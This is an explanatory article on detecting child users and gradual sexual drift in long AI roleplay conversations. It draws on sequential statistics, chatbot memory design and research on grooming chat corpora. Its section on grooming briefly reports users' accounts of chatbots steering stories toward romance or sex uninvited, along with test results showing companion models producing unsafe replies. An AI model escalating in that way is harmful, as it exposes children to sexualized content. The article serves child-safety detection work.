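# Detecting Age Cues and Sexualized Drift in Long AI Roleplay Conversations

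## The detection problem and its terms

Companion and roleplay chatbots are programs that play a character in an open-ended written conversation. A large language model, trained on huge amounts of writing to continue a text, generates the character's lines, and the user writes the rest of the story. Many users are adults who want romance in the fiction, and some want sex. Other users are children. An operator who wants to keep sexual roleplay away from children has to judge how old the user probably is and where the story is heading, and in a long conversation neither may be clear from any single message. The simplest automatic filters check one message at a time, so they may well miss harm that builds up this slowly.

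In an invented roleplay of about 400 turns, where a turn is one message by one party, a user and a chatbot write an adventure about an airship crew. The chatbot plays the navigator. Around turn 20, the user stops because double science starts in ten minutes. Around turn 150, the user has to hand over the phone at nine because it is a school night. The story between those turns involves a storm, a mutiny and a map with a missing piece. By turn 240, the navigator has begun complimenting the user's character, and by turn 310, the plot is mostly about their courtship.

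A per-message filter is a classifier that judges each message by itself. It would pass every message in this story. The message at turn 20 is a remark about a lesson, at turn 150 a household rule about phones, at turn 240 a compliment between two fictional aviators, and at turn 310 a chaste love story like those in any library. Each verdict is correct for that message alone, but the filter would miss that a child is probably in a romance with a machine, because the evidence is spread over 300 turns.

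The lesson and the phone rule are age cues, meaning anything in a conversation that raises or lowers the likelihood that the user is under 18. A mortgage is also an age cue, because minors rarely have one. The first two cues are weak, since teachers also have double science and parents also collect phones at nine, but weak cues that agree with one another can add up to good evidence. The slow turn toward courtship may be the start of sexualized drift, a gradual rise in romantic or sexual content over many turns, each a small step from the last.

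To use them together, a system needs a conversation-level classifier, which judges many turns jointly. This can be as simple as a language model given written instructions and the whole transcript. *Lattice* (2026), a paper on guardrails for conversational agents, includes an example in which the model is instructed to look for, among other things, repeated or escalating requests for increasingly offensive material, and not to flag playful or consensual talk. A per-message filter could not detect escalation, because that requires comparing messages.

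### What the chatbot keeps of a long story

A detector can analyze only what the system has kept, so how these chatbots store a story matters. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) explains that on Character.AI, a platform where users write and share characters, a character's creator must enter a name and a greeting and may add a description. The platform feeds these fields to a language model, which plays the character, usually starting from the greeting.

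The model carries nothing over from one reply to the next, so the software assembles a new text for it to continue each time. According to *Character Design*, part of the documentation for the open-source roleplay program SillyTavern, every request includes the character's name, description, personality and scenario, and the chat history fills the space left in the context window. The context window is the total amount of text a model can consider at one time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Dartmouth's *How do I view the context window?* compares it to working memory. Once the conversation outgrows the window, the oldest messages drop out.

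How soon this happens depends on the model. SillyTavern warns that a 1,000-token character takes up half of a 2,048-token window and leaves room for about three exchanges. Current windows are far larger than those of older models like this, but roleplays can also be very long. In *MOOM*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) collected 28 Chinese roleplay dialogues averaging 600 turns. At 200 tokens a turn, that would be 120,000 tokens. They had asked their writers for at least 500 turns, so the average doesn't show how long ordinary users' roleplays run. They note that in narratives of this length, models often overlook or confuse what the user said earlier.

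Developers work around the limit by keeping a shorter record outside the window. SillyTavern can fold older messages into a running summary. Chen and colleagues' system groups the dialogue into sets of six exchanges, summarizes them in two rounds, and keeps a user profile with entries such as name, preferences and profession. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) describes a system that keeps a sliding window of recent messages and searches its stored memories for those most similar to the current message. Some systems also carry memory from one session to the next. *ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stores session summaries, memories of particular episodes and a consolidated model of the user. ChatGPT's memory also draws on past chats, although OpenAI cautions that it does not retain every detail.

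These designs select memories for their use in storytelling, not for their value as evidence. In the system of Chen and colleagues, each memory has a score that decays with time and rises when the memory is retrieved. A mention of a phone curfew is irrelevant to a story about an airship, so the system would rarely retrieve it and its score would fall. A similarity search during a courtship scene would also be unlikely to return a remark about double science. A conversation-level classifier that reads only the chatbot's own context could therefore find a romance but no age cues at turn 310. To avoid this, it needs the full transcript or a separate running record of the cues.

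### Three cases that need different detectors

In a roleplay, user age is the age of the person typing, and character age is the age of a figure in the story. A detector has to judge them separately because they matter in different situations.

In the airship story, the danger is that the chatbot turns the story sexual when the user is a minor. Only the user's age matters here. Both characters may be 30, and the text might be unremarkable if an adult were reading it. The detector needs age cues about the user and some measure of drift early enough to act on them.

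An adult may also be writing a story with a character who is a minor or becomes one. A detector that estimates only the user's age would correctly classify the user as an adult and let the conversation through. The character's age may be in the description from the start, or the plot may reveal or change it hundreds of turns later, so a story can become unacceptable without any change in tone. Content filters come closer to covering this case. The categories in *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of safety in roleplay companions, include sexual content and sexual content involving minors. But both labels describe what a text contains, and as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, a moderation model may identify harmful content without determining who is speaking.

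The detector must also leave alone adults engaged in lawful adult fiction. This constraint is hard to meet because romance builds gradually in most love stories. Kieserman and colleagues examined the descriptions of 1,468 of the most popular characters on Character.AI and found that 63% set up an intimate relationship with the user. In the Reddit posts they read by the platform's users, complaints about too little sexual content were far more common than complaints about too much. Some posters reported that filters cut replies off halfway or blocked scenes as mild as a hug. These posters are not a random sample of users, but the problem they describe is a real drawback of crude filtering.

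School vocabulary does not separate the three cases. A fifth of those popular characters had a school or other educational setting, and 21% of the 344 with a stated age included a figure aged 13 to 17. Kieserman and colleagues take these as a hint that the platform had many young users. That is a reasonable guess about a population, but a detector has to avoid inferring a user's age from a character's age in a single conversation.

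Detecting a user's age from conversation requires speaker binding, which means deciding whether a cue is about the user, a character, a relative or the user's past self. Zhang and colleagues require their system to attach each cue to a person before counting it. A user's memories of school, a child's homework, a quoted passage and the chatbot's own guesses cannot support a claim about the user's present age. Their dialogues come from emotional support and study help, where people mostly speak as themselves. Roleplay is harder because the user also says "I" when speaking as a character. A line about an exam tomorrow may be the user briefly stepping out of the story, or it may be part of the character's dialogue.

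Age prediction estimates from behavior or text whether an account belongs to a minor, without checking a document or a face. Koh (2026) reports in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* that OpenAI gives a teen account to registered users whom its system detects as under 18. Because age prediction estimates only the user's age, it does not identify cases where an adult's story involves a child.

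### Grooming as the nearest older problem

Researchers worked on a closely related problem, detecting grooming, before companion chatbots existed. *Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation* (Greijer and Doek, 2025) describes grooming as a process of building a relationship with a child, in person or online, to facilitate sexual contact. Much of that process can consist of friendly messages that would look harmless one by one, so research on grooming conversations is the natural place to look for methods. Some of the recorded conversations come from decoys, who are volunteers, police officers or researchers posing as children in a chat.

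Sexualized drift in roleplay differs from grooming mainly in who escalates. In grooming, an adult escalates on purpose, and intent is part of the definition that Greijer and Doek propose. In a roleplay, the model itself may escalate, without any plan to do so. Among the Reddit posts that Kieserman and colleagues collected, a small group of users described chatbots that steered stories toward romance or sex uninvited, sometimes in stories about a family. These are users' own accounts, and the study did not examine the conversations.

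Experiments give some support to the idea that failures come late in a conversation, though the evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play companions to simulated users. The average share of unsafe dialogues rose from 9.8% with one exchange to 28.1% with seven. In about 84% of the unsafe seven-exchange dialogues, the first failure came after the opening reply, so testing only that reply would have missed most of them. However, the researchers had instructed the simulated users to apply pressure, and sexual content was only one of the 13 kinds of harm counted. A companion that replies seven times also has seven chances to fail, so the rise is as compatible with a modest chance of failure at each reply as it is with drift.

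A detector built to recognize predatory adults may rely on the wrong signs if the chatbot is the one escalating. The child may write very little, so the classifier has to analyze both sides of the conversation. The operator has an advantage over a messaging service because it controls the chatbot and can change its next reply.

Greijer and Doek note that slow grooming of a single victim still occurs but is not the most frequent form of online sexual exploitation. Citing a 2013 British threat assessment, they add that the time between first contact and an offense is often extremely short. A detector that looks only for gradual escalation would miss abrupt cases, so a per-message filter is still of some use alongside it.

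### Scoring a detector

Suppose, using invented numbers, a conversation-level classifier checks 100 roleplay conversations for underage users, and ten of the users are minors.

| | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is a minor | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| User is an adult | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Suppose a classifier checks 100 users, 10 of them minors, and flags 8 of the minors and 4 of the 90 adults. Precision is the share of flagged users who are minors, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of minors that the classifier flags, 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of adults that it flags, 4 of 90, or 4.4%. The base rate is the share of minors among all users checked, 10%. When the base rate is much lower, the same recall and false positive rate yield far worse precision. If the target is harm, the same definitions apply to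 harmful and harmless cases instead of minors and adults.

Accuracy is a poor measure. This classifier is right 94 times in 100, but one that never flagged anyone would be right 90 times and miss every minor. Improving either precision or recall also tends to lower the other. A more sensitive setting might catch nine of the ten minors but wrongly flag 13 adults, which would raise recall to 90% and cut precision to 41%. The better setting depends on what happens after a flag, since a milder story harms an adult less than a locked account.

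The column of passed conversations also needs careful interpretation, because two of those 88 users are children. Zhang and colleagues' system returns the negative label when there is too little evidence about a user, and they stress that this does not verify that the user is an adult.

The table also doesn't show when each alarm was raised. A classifier that flagged all eight minors on the last turn of their conversations would have the same precision and recall as one that flagged them on turn 30. Warning latency, the number of turns before a system raises an alarm, therefore has to be measured separately. In the airship story, an alarm at turn 160 would come after both age cues and before the first compliment, while one at turn 390 would come after most of the romance.

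## The statistical case for reading whole conversations

A per-message filter misses the airship romance, and one might suspect that someone simply set its threshold too high. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because of the rule that such a filter applies. It gives each message xₜ a score g(xₜ) and flags the conversation if the highest score reaches a threshold τ:

max g(xₜ) ≥ τ

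Nothing else about the conversation affects the verdict, including how many messages came close.

A sequential detector keeps a running total instead. To judge user age, it takes each of the user's messages and divides the probability that a minor would write it by the probability that an adult would. This is the likelihood ratio, and a value above 1 points toward a minor. Adding the logarithms of the ratios is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, so the evidence after n messages is

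Lₙ = Σ log [ P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, minor) / P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, adult) ]

Abraham Wald introduced this kind of test in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The detector keeps reading while the total lies between two limits and classifies the conversation when the total crosses one of them. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general form in which each probability is conditional on the earlier messages, so the same sentence can be strong evidence in one conversation and no evidence in another.

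*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) uses the contrast between the two rules to define gradual harm. A conversation qualifies if it is harmful overall, every message scores below τ on its own, and some function of the history passes a threshold. The definition requires only that such a function exist, and finding a good one is harder. The paper's hand-built combination of three history signals scored about 0.60 on artificial eight-exchange conversations, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Language models that read the full transcripts scored close to 1 on the same conversations. Detecting this kind of harm requires access to the history, but a crude summary may be little better than having no history.

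### Adding up age cues

Suppose that 5% of users are minors and that minors are 2.5 times as likely as adults to make a remark about homework. The odds that a user is a minor start at 1 to 19. One remark multiplies them by 2.5, which gives 2.5 to 19, a probability of about 12%. Six independent cues of the same strength multiply the starting odds by 2.5 six times, or by about 244, which gives 244 to 19, a probability of about 93%.

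No threshold on single messages can reproduce this result. Each cue by itself gives a 12% probability that the user is a minor, so a filter that flags only higher values would miss the user with six cues. A filter with a lower threshold would flag every such remark on the platform, and if minors and adults write equally often, 88% of those remarks would come from adults. The running total can also include evidence that the user is an adult. If a mention of a mortgage is 20 times likelier from an adult, it divides the odds that the user is a minor by 20, which lowers the probability from 93% to 39%.

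The calculation so far treats the user's other messages as neutral, which overstates the probability that the user is a minor. Suppose minors mention school in 5% of their messages and adults in 2%. A message that doesn't mention school is then slightly more likely to come from an adult, and about 30 such messages cancel one cue. Six cues in 40 messages put the probability that the user is a minor at 82%. Six cues in 200 messages put it at 3%, which is below the starting point, because an adult would mention school about four times in 200 messages and a minor about ten. A detector that counts cues but ignores the other messages will eventually flag almost anyone who chats for long enough.

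Weak cues also take many messages to add up. For small error rates, Tartakovsky and colleagues give the expected length of Wald's test as roughly the threshold divided by the average evidence per observation. Limiting the chance of wrongly flagging an adult to 1% sets the upper threshold at about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. At the rates above, a minor's average message adds 0.016, so the detector would need about 280 messages from the user, but a 400-turn story contains only about 200. School remarks alone would usually not be enough to reach a decision before the airship story ended, though a practical detector would draw on many kinds of cue, some of them much stronger.

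### When the cues are not independent

The 93% figure depends heavily on the remarks being independent. A teacher might mention double science, a fire drill, a detention and a school trip, and also say that phones go in a drawer at nine and stay out of the bedrooms. These six remarks reflect only two facts, that the person spends weekdays in a school and that the household has a rule about phones. Two independent facts at 2.5 each give odds of 6.25 to 19, or about 25%. A detector that counted all six remarks separately would report a 93% chance that such users are minors, when about three in four are adults.

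Wald's formula handles this correctly in principle. Once earlier messages have shown that the user spends the day in a school, a teacher is about as likely as a pupil to mention a fire drill, so the ratio for that message is close to 1 and it adds almost no evidence. According to Tartakovsky and colleagues, Tze Leung Lai proved in 1981 that the test remains close to optimal for dependent observations, provided that the average evidence per observation settles to a constant. But the proof assumes that the detector has the conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each message given the earlier ones. A program that scores messages separately and adds up the scores doesn't have these probabilities, so it counts repeated evidence as new evidence.

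Misattributed cues also distort the estimate. Suppose the detector also counts remarks about a user's child or about a character, and that these occur in a further 2% of everyone's messages. The rates become 7% for minors and 4% for adults, the true ratio falls to 1.75, and six cues imply only a 60% probability that the user is a minor. A detector still using 2.5 would report 93%. The error can be much larger in roleplay, because a story about an academy produces school remarks in nearly every scene. These remarks would all push the total in the same direction, so a longer conversation would make the detector assign a higher probability to the wrong conclusion. The detector therefore has to do speaker binding before it adds up the cues.

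### A running total for drift

User age normally stays the same throughout a conversation, so every message from the user bears on a single question. Drift starts at some point, and the detector doesn't know where. For this case E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954. In a simple version, each message gets a score sₜ for romantic or sexual content, and the detector updates a total C:

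Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

The detector subtracts a constant, k, from each message's score. k should lie between the usual score of a harmless message and the usual score during drift, so that the total tends to fall in ordinary conversation and rise once drift has begun. The full statistical version, explained in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), replaces sₜ − k with a log-likelihood ratio, whose average is negative before the change and positive after it.

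Suppose every message in a courtship scores 0.3. A filter that checks each message against a threshold of 0.8 will flag none of them. A running total that subtracts k = 0.2 from each score before adding it grows by 0.1 per message and reaches an alarm level of 1 at the tenth message.

The total can't fall below zero, so a long harmless opening doesn't delay the alarm. Suppose the courtship begins after 200 messages of harmless adventure, each of which would lower the total by 0.1 without the floor. The total would then be −20 when the courtship began, and it would take 210 messages of courtship to reach 1 and set off the alarm, instead of ten with the floor.

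A jump detector, which compares each message with the one before and looks for a sudden rise, misses the kind of drift that matters here because each step is small. The table applies the three rules to invented conversations, with the jump detector set to react to any rise of more than 0.2.

| Scores in the conversation | Filter at 0.8 | Jump above 0.2 | Cumulative sum (k = 0.2, alarm at 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
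| 0.3 in every message | Never | Never | Message 10 |
| Rising from 0.1 by 0.01 per message | Message 70 | Never | Message 24 |
| 0.1 throughout, then a single 0.9 | At that message | At that message | Never |

In the rising conversation, the cumulative sum raises the alarm 46 messages before the filter, when the score has reached only 0.34. If the score had leveled off at 0.7, the filter would never have raised an alarm. In the last row, the cumulative sum misses a single explicit message. That message adds 0.7 to the total, which is not enough to trigger the alarm, and the next seven harmless messages bring the total back to zero. An operator can cover both cases by running both kinds of detector. Mishra and colleagues designed their history-based layer to supplement per-message filters.

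To catch slow change, Mishra and colleagues compare the current state of a conversation with its beginning instead of with the previous message. This suits an office assistant better than a roleplay, where the story can reasonably move far from its opening in subject and tone. An airship adventure may end up on a desert island, and a detector that measures distance from the start would flag that change of plot as readily as a courtship. A roleplay detector needs to measure movement toward sexual content specifically. Even then, the total movement rises just as fast in an adult's slow-burning love story.

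### Scores that add up to nothing

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) gives a short proof that averaging message scores can't flag a conversation unless at least one message would be flagged on its own by the same threshold. An average never exceeds the largest number in it. Four messages scored at 0.5 average 0.5, and so do four hundred, so persistence never raises the conversation's score above a threshold of 0.7.

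Corll's alternative starts from the highest score and adds bonuses, mainly for the share of the user's messages that match suspicious phrases. It caught 90.8% of 588 attempts to manipulate a chatbot and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations. Some of the false alarms came from roleplay, where telling the model to play a character is normal. Corll built most of the attacks from sentences in the categories that the program looks for, so the 90.8% overstates how well it detects attacks. On two further collections, in which the messages used innocent language throughout, the program caught no attacks because its phrase list scored every message zero, and combining those scores still gave zero.

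Every method that adds up isolated judgments can miss evidence that depends on earlier messages. A compliment between two aviators may score nothing by itself but be informative after 200 turns without one. To detect this, the scorer has to read the earlier messages, as Wald's conditional probabilities require.

Where the individual scores do carry some signal, adding them up mainly reduces false alarms. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a cumulative sum to detect jailbreaks, conversations in which a user tries to talk a model into breaking its rules. Compared with the same system without the sum, the false positive rate was lower, at 7.9% instead of 13.8%. But recall also fell, from 93.8% to 88.7%, and the alarms came later, on average 1.11 exchanges before the model gave in instead of 1.49.

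Yan and colleagues set k equal to the average score of harmless conversations, which would need changing for roleplay. With that setting, nothing pulls chance fluctuations in the running total back toward zero. This hardly matters in their main test set, where dialogues run to about five exchanges. Over hundreds of turns, however, a harmless conversation's total tends to grow with the square root of its length and eventually crosses any fixed limit. Setting k somewhat above the harmless average would prevent most of this growth, though it would also hide very mild drift.

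### What a window loses

In the airship story, 130 turns separate the lesson from the phone rule. A window of 100 turns never contains both, so a detector that processes each window separately cannot combine them.

Lai devised a windowed cumulative sum for dependent data, and Tartakovsky and colleagues report that its window should cover at least |log α| / I observations, where α is the tolerated probability of a false alarm and I is the average evidence per observation after the change. This is roughly the number of observations it takes for the total to reach its alarm level. In the drift example, it takes ten messages. The total over a window of eight could never exceed 0.8, even if the courtship went on for a thousand messages. For the school remarks, with α at 1%, the same formula gives about 280 of the user's messages.

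The exponentially weighted moving average, which Xie and colleagues also describe, discounts old scores more gradually. Each new score gets a fixed weight, and the weights of all older scores shrink by the same proportion at each step. If new scores get a weight of 5%, the lesson at turn 20 has about a thousandth of its original weight by turn 150. This may be reasonable for drift, since a scene that cooled off long ago matters less than the current one, but it doesn't suit age cues, because a user who was 13 at turn 20 is still a child at turn 400.

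Operators can often avoid this kind of forgetting, because a running total is a single number that they can keep after the text behind it has left the context window. An age detector also needs a record of past cues, because the total alone doesn't show whether the detector has already counted a cue such as a fire drill.

### Repeated checks and long conversations

A detector that checks after every message has many chances to be wrong. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000. *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test* (Moustakides, 2014) gives a formula for the average wait until a false alarm, which here is 1,000 messages. Even so, about a third of harmless 400-message conversations would contain at least one false alarm.

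Cumulative sums have the same problem. According to Xie and colleagues, the probability of a false alarm within m observations is approximately 1 − e^(−λm), where λ is one divided by the average wait for a false alarm. To keep that probability at 1% over 400 messages, the average wait must be about 40,000 messages. This requires a higher alarm level, which delays the detection of real changes. They illustrate the tradeoff with simulated data whose average shifts at observation 500 by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see on a graph. A cumulative sum with an alarm level of 2 detects the shift 60 observations later. A level of 1 would detect it sooner but raises a false alarm at observation 112.

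The alarm level only has to rise slowly as conversations get longer. For Lai's windowed version, a level of log(2m/α) keeps the probability of a false alarm in any stretch of m observations below α. With α at 1%, moving from stretches of 40 messages to stretches of 400 raises the level from 9.0 to 11.3, so the detector needs about a quarter more evidence to cover ten times the length.

Wald's test does better still when applied to a fixed fact such as age. If the ratios are correct, an adult's ordinary messages keep lowering the total, and the chance that it ever reaches log 100 is at most 1%, however long the conversation lasts. If the ratios are incorrect, this guarantee no longer holds, and the teacher's total would keep rising with every mention of school.

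Since nobody knows the exact ratios for human conversation, operators can set the alarm threshold from examples. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) check a score at every exchange but choose the threshold using entire conversations, so the calibration accounts for the repeated checks. With enough example attacks, they can guarantee that the system stops, say, 95% of new attacks before an unsafe reply appears. The guarantee holds for any score function, provided that the new attacks resemble the examples. They point out that it covers only missed attacks, so a system could satisfy it by blocking every conversation. The number of false alarms depends on how good the score is. Calibrating on harmless conversations would limit false alarms in the same way, but the examples would have to include roleplays as long as those on the platform.

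### When a per-message filter is enough

Statisticians have studied the per-message rule for decades as the Shewhart chart, which factories use for quality control. The chart compares only the current measurement with a limit. Moustakides proved that no rule does better if an alarm counts only when it comes on the first observation after a change. Considering earlier measurements also helps little when the change is large. In one of the paper's examples, a measurement jumps by about six standard deviations. The chart catches the jump in an average of no more than 1.001 observations, even when the limit is high enough that false alarms are an average of 1,000 observations apart.

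Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, show that when an alarm on the second observation also counts as a success, the rule with the best average success rate has to combine recent observations. Their proof, like the basic form of Moustakides's, assumes independent observations with known distributions. They caution that the analysis doesn't apply without modification to dependent data or estimated distributions. Any conversation would be dependent data.

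Still, the theorem helps identify where a filter is enough, which depends on what the operator counts as the change. If the harm is a single explicit message, that message is the change, and it is usually a large one. A filter that checks the chatbot's replies before the user sees them can block it. The alarm comes after the courtship that led up to the message, but the delay matters little to an operator who cares only about explicit text. A single message can also be strong evidence of age. If minors are 500 times more likely than adults to say plainly that they are 14, that statement raises the probability that the user is a minor from 5% to 96%, assuming that the user is speaking and not a character.

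The filter catches nothing if no message is ever explicit. A chatbot can carry on a chaste romance with a child for months while every message scores 0.3. An operator needs a detector that responds to the accumulation across messages if they consider such a romance harmful in itself, or if they want to change the chatbot's behavior before its first explicit reply.

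## What records of real grooming conversations show

The value to an operator of tracking warning signs as they accumulate depends on how slowly harm develops. The closest available records are chats in which an adult approached someone they believed was a child, and nearly all the chats researchers can study come from a single archive.

### One archive behind four datasets

Perverted-Justice was an American group whose volunteers posed as children in public chat rooms and helped the police convict adults who approached them. It published a chat only after a conviction. *Perverted Justice Chatlogs* (2024), the Forensic Linguistic Databank's copy at Aston University, contains 614 chats from 2003 to 2019. *The Language of Online Child Sexual Groomers* (Kinzel, 2021) used 622. *Toward Integrated Solutions* (2025), a review of grooming research, lists 16 studies that used these chats directly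 and ten that used PAN-2012, a corpus whose offenders also come from Perverted-Justice.

PAN, a series of text-analysis contests, built that corpus for one of its competitions. PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012) asked entrants to identify the offenders among the users, then find the lines most typical of the offenders' behavior. Entrants did far worse on the second task. Offenders are rare in the corpus, as they are online. *A Novel Way of Identifying Cyber Predators* (2017) counts 142 among more than 97,000 users in the training data and 254 among more than 218,000 in the test data, or about one user in 800 overall.

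The harmless chats in PAN-2012 come from public internet chat rooms and from Omegle, a site that paired strangers at random. Some are sexual conversations between consenting adults, which makes the task harder and more realistic. But *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) notes that the collection has almost no conversations between people who are close to each other. A detector trained on it would therefore have had almost no harmless examples of the long, affectionate talk that a roleplay courtship most resembles.

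PAN-2012 also can't show drift, because its organizers split chats wherever the participants paused for more than 25 minutes, intended to drop pieces longer than 150 messages, and left the remaining pieces in no order. ChatCoder2, a 2011 dataset, contains 497 complete Perverted-Justice chats, 155 of them with a label on every message, but it has no harmless chats. Vogt and colleagues therefore built PANC from the complete grooming chats in ChatCoder2 and harmless pieces from PAN-2012.

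| Dataset | Grooming chats | Harmless chats | What the labels describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perverted-Justice | About 620, complete | None | No labels, but every offender has a conviction |
| PAN-2012 | About 5,700 pieces | About 216,000 pieces | Each user |
| ChatCoder2 | 497, complete | None | Each message, in 155 chats |
| PANC | The 497 from ChatCoder2 | 29,331 pieces from PAN-2012 | Each chat |

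The grooming chats in PANC average 2,075 messages, while the harmless pieces average 36. A program that flagged every long conversation would score well on such data even if it ignored the text. Vogt and colleagues avoid this by cutting the grooming chats into pieces before they measure accuracy, but they acknowledge that they don't know how often their system would wrongly flag a complete harmless chat. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (An, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) treats the harmless pieces as if they were whole conversations. A false positive rate measured on 36-message fragments is a poor estimate of the rate for a 400-turn roleplay, in which a detector has over ten times as many chances to raise a false alarm.

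### From stage theories to labels

Most of the labeling draws on two theories of how grooming proceeds. Rachel O'Connell proposed the first in 2003, with five stages. In the first two, friendship forming and relationship forming, the adult gets acquainted with the child and then talks about the child's daily life. In the third, risk assessment, the adult tries to judge the chance of being discovered. In the fourth, exclusivity, the adult claims a special bond with the child. The fifth stage is sexual. Some researchers count plans to meet as a sixth stage, and others include them in the fifth.

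The second, the luring communication theory of Olson and colleagues (2007), is less sequential. The adult gains access to a child and builds false trust, then begins a cycle of entrapment that includes getting the child used to sexual topics, isolating the child from other people and seeking a meeting. Under this theory, we should expect these behaviors to repeat.

ChatCoder2 turned this second theory into four labels for individual messages: exchange of personal information, grooming, approach, and other. The "grooming" label is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word and mainly covers messages that introduce sexual topics, while "approach" covers moves toward physical contact. To train a detector, An and colleagues count grooming and approach messages as risky and all others as safe, reasoning that people also exchange personal information in ordinary conversations.

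These labels are fair for each message by itself, but under them the slow trust-building that the theory puts first is safe. A detector trained on them therefore learns to flag only sexual content or talk of a meeting. An operator who wants a warning before the first sexual message would need different labels.

### The stages recur and overlap

If the stages of grooming came in a fixed order, a detector could use them to tell how far a conversation had progressed and treat trust-building as a warning of what comes next. For *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming* (Gupta, Kumaraguru and Sureka, 2012), a psychologist marked O'Connell's stages, with meetings as a sixth, in 75 Perverted-Justice chats. Relationship forming took up about 40% of the lines, sexual talk 24% and plans to meet 17%. Plans to meet appeared throughout the chats, though readers of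 O'Connell's theory had expected them at the end. Conversations moved from planning a meeting to another stage 404 times, a fifth of all stage changes in the sample. That implies about 27 stage changes per chat, whereas going through six stages once in order would produce five.

Black, Wollis and colleagues (2015), in *A linguistic analysis of grooming strategies of online child sex offenders*, tested the order of the stages with a word-counting program. They divided the offender's side of 44 chats into five equal parts and checked whether the vocabulary of each stage peaked in the matching part. Friendship words were no more common in the first fifth than elsewhere, and relationship words were no more common in the second. Risk words, which the theory puts third, were more frequent in the first two fifths than in the third. Exclusivity words fit the predicted order better, as they were more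 common in the third and fourth fifths than in the first. The test is crude because it assumes that all stages are equally long and that each has its own vocabulary, but its result agrees with the psychologist's reading. Aitken, Gaskell and Hodkinson, in *Online Sexual Grooming*, also found no consecutive order, though in only eight transcripts.

The stages of grooming are hard to tell apart. Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz (2021), in *Implications of Using Internet Sting Corpora to Approximate Underage Victims*, report that changes between stages were often quick and stages overlapped. They merged relationship forming with exclusivity because the two were so similar.

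The labels do show some order on average. When An and colleagues added up the ChatCoder2 labels over the course of the chats, personal information came first, followed by grooming and approach. This is compatible with the other findings, since a topic can tend to appear first and still come back twenty times. A detector therefore shouldn't require one stage before it looks for the next. The running totals described earlier don't require this.

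### How soon the chats turn sexual

The best measurement of how quickly grooming conversations become sexual comes from Tudini, Ey and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting children online*. They looked for the post at which each of the 100 most recent transcripts in the Perverted-Justice archive became sexual. Among the 94 conversations they kept, the median was post 67, about 5% of the way through. Thirty-five became sexual within the first 50 posts, and only 12 took more than 200. The slowest offender took 3,665 posts.

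These figures make grooming look slower than it was because they exclude 12 conversations in which a screen name or the first few posts were already sexual. The researchers left these out because they wanted to study the friendly opening. With them included, nearly half of the 106 conversations had turned sexual by post 50.

The ChatCoder2 labels suggest a similar pace. Vogt and colleagues found that chats accumulated about 20 messages labeled as grooming by a median of 90 messages in. The spread was very wide, with a standard deviation of about 200 messages, and they found no typical length for the innocent opening. Both measurements draw on the same archive, so their agreement is stronger evidence that the coding is reliable than that grooming in general follows this pace.

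A per-message filter would probably do better on these chats than the airship story suggests, because it would often have something to find within the first hundred messages, with most of the conversation still to come. It would still miss some turning points. Tudini and colleagues classed 18 of the 94 as suggestive language, and they settled several others only by reading the surrounding posts. They also marked many earlier posts that weren't clearly sexual but hinted at romantic interest or were things no adult should send to a child. Three other readers checked a sample of ten transcripts and reached 90% agreement on the turning point, so people who read the whole exchange can locate it fairly well.

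Ringenberg and colleagues noticed that messages became more graphic over the course of long sexual passages. Gradual harm is therefore common in these records, but much of the buildup before the first sexual message fits into a few dozen messages. Greijer and Doek also remark that online offenses can follow very soon after first contact. A classifier that needs several hundred messages to classify a conversation would usually be too late.

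Grooming can progress in few messages and still take days. In Black and colleagues' sample, contact lasted nine days on average, spread over about five conversations, and the longest contact lasted 47 days. A detector that resets with every session would have lost the earlier part of many of these chats.

It is unclear how far the pace of these conversations carries over to chatbots. A chatbot roleplay has no in-person meeting to arrange, so the story may take much longer to turn sexual. It may also turn sexual at once if the user's character invites it.

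### Decoys are not children

In nearly all these chats, the supposed child was an adult decoy or police officer. According to *The DVL in the Details*, Ringenberg's dissertation, decoys and officers are not allowed to make the first contact, begin sexual talk or suggest a meeting. But they want evidence, so they often respond positively where a child might feel awkward.

Ringenberg and colleagues compared 60 American chats, all with convicted offenders: 20 with Perverted-Justice volunteers, 20 with police officers and 20 with real underage victims. The volunteers and officers, posing as children, often pressed offenders to state their intentions outright, while in the victims' chats the offender did most of the prompting on sexual topics. Real victims also ended uncomfortable exchanges sooner and more firmly.

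| Share of chats containing | Volunteers | Police | Real victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of the age difference | 95% | 90% | 35% |
| Talk of the other person's sexual history | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| Personal compliments | 100% | 83% | 65% |

Length may explain part of this gap. The volunteers' chats averaged 1,425 lines and the victims' 523, and a longer chat has more room for any given topic. But the police chats averaged only 257 lines, and 90% of them still mentioned the age difference. Ringenberg and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. The victims often already knew the offender, so both sides knew about the age difference and had no need to discuss it, whereas strangers tend to give their ages at the start.

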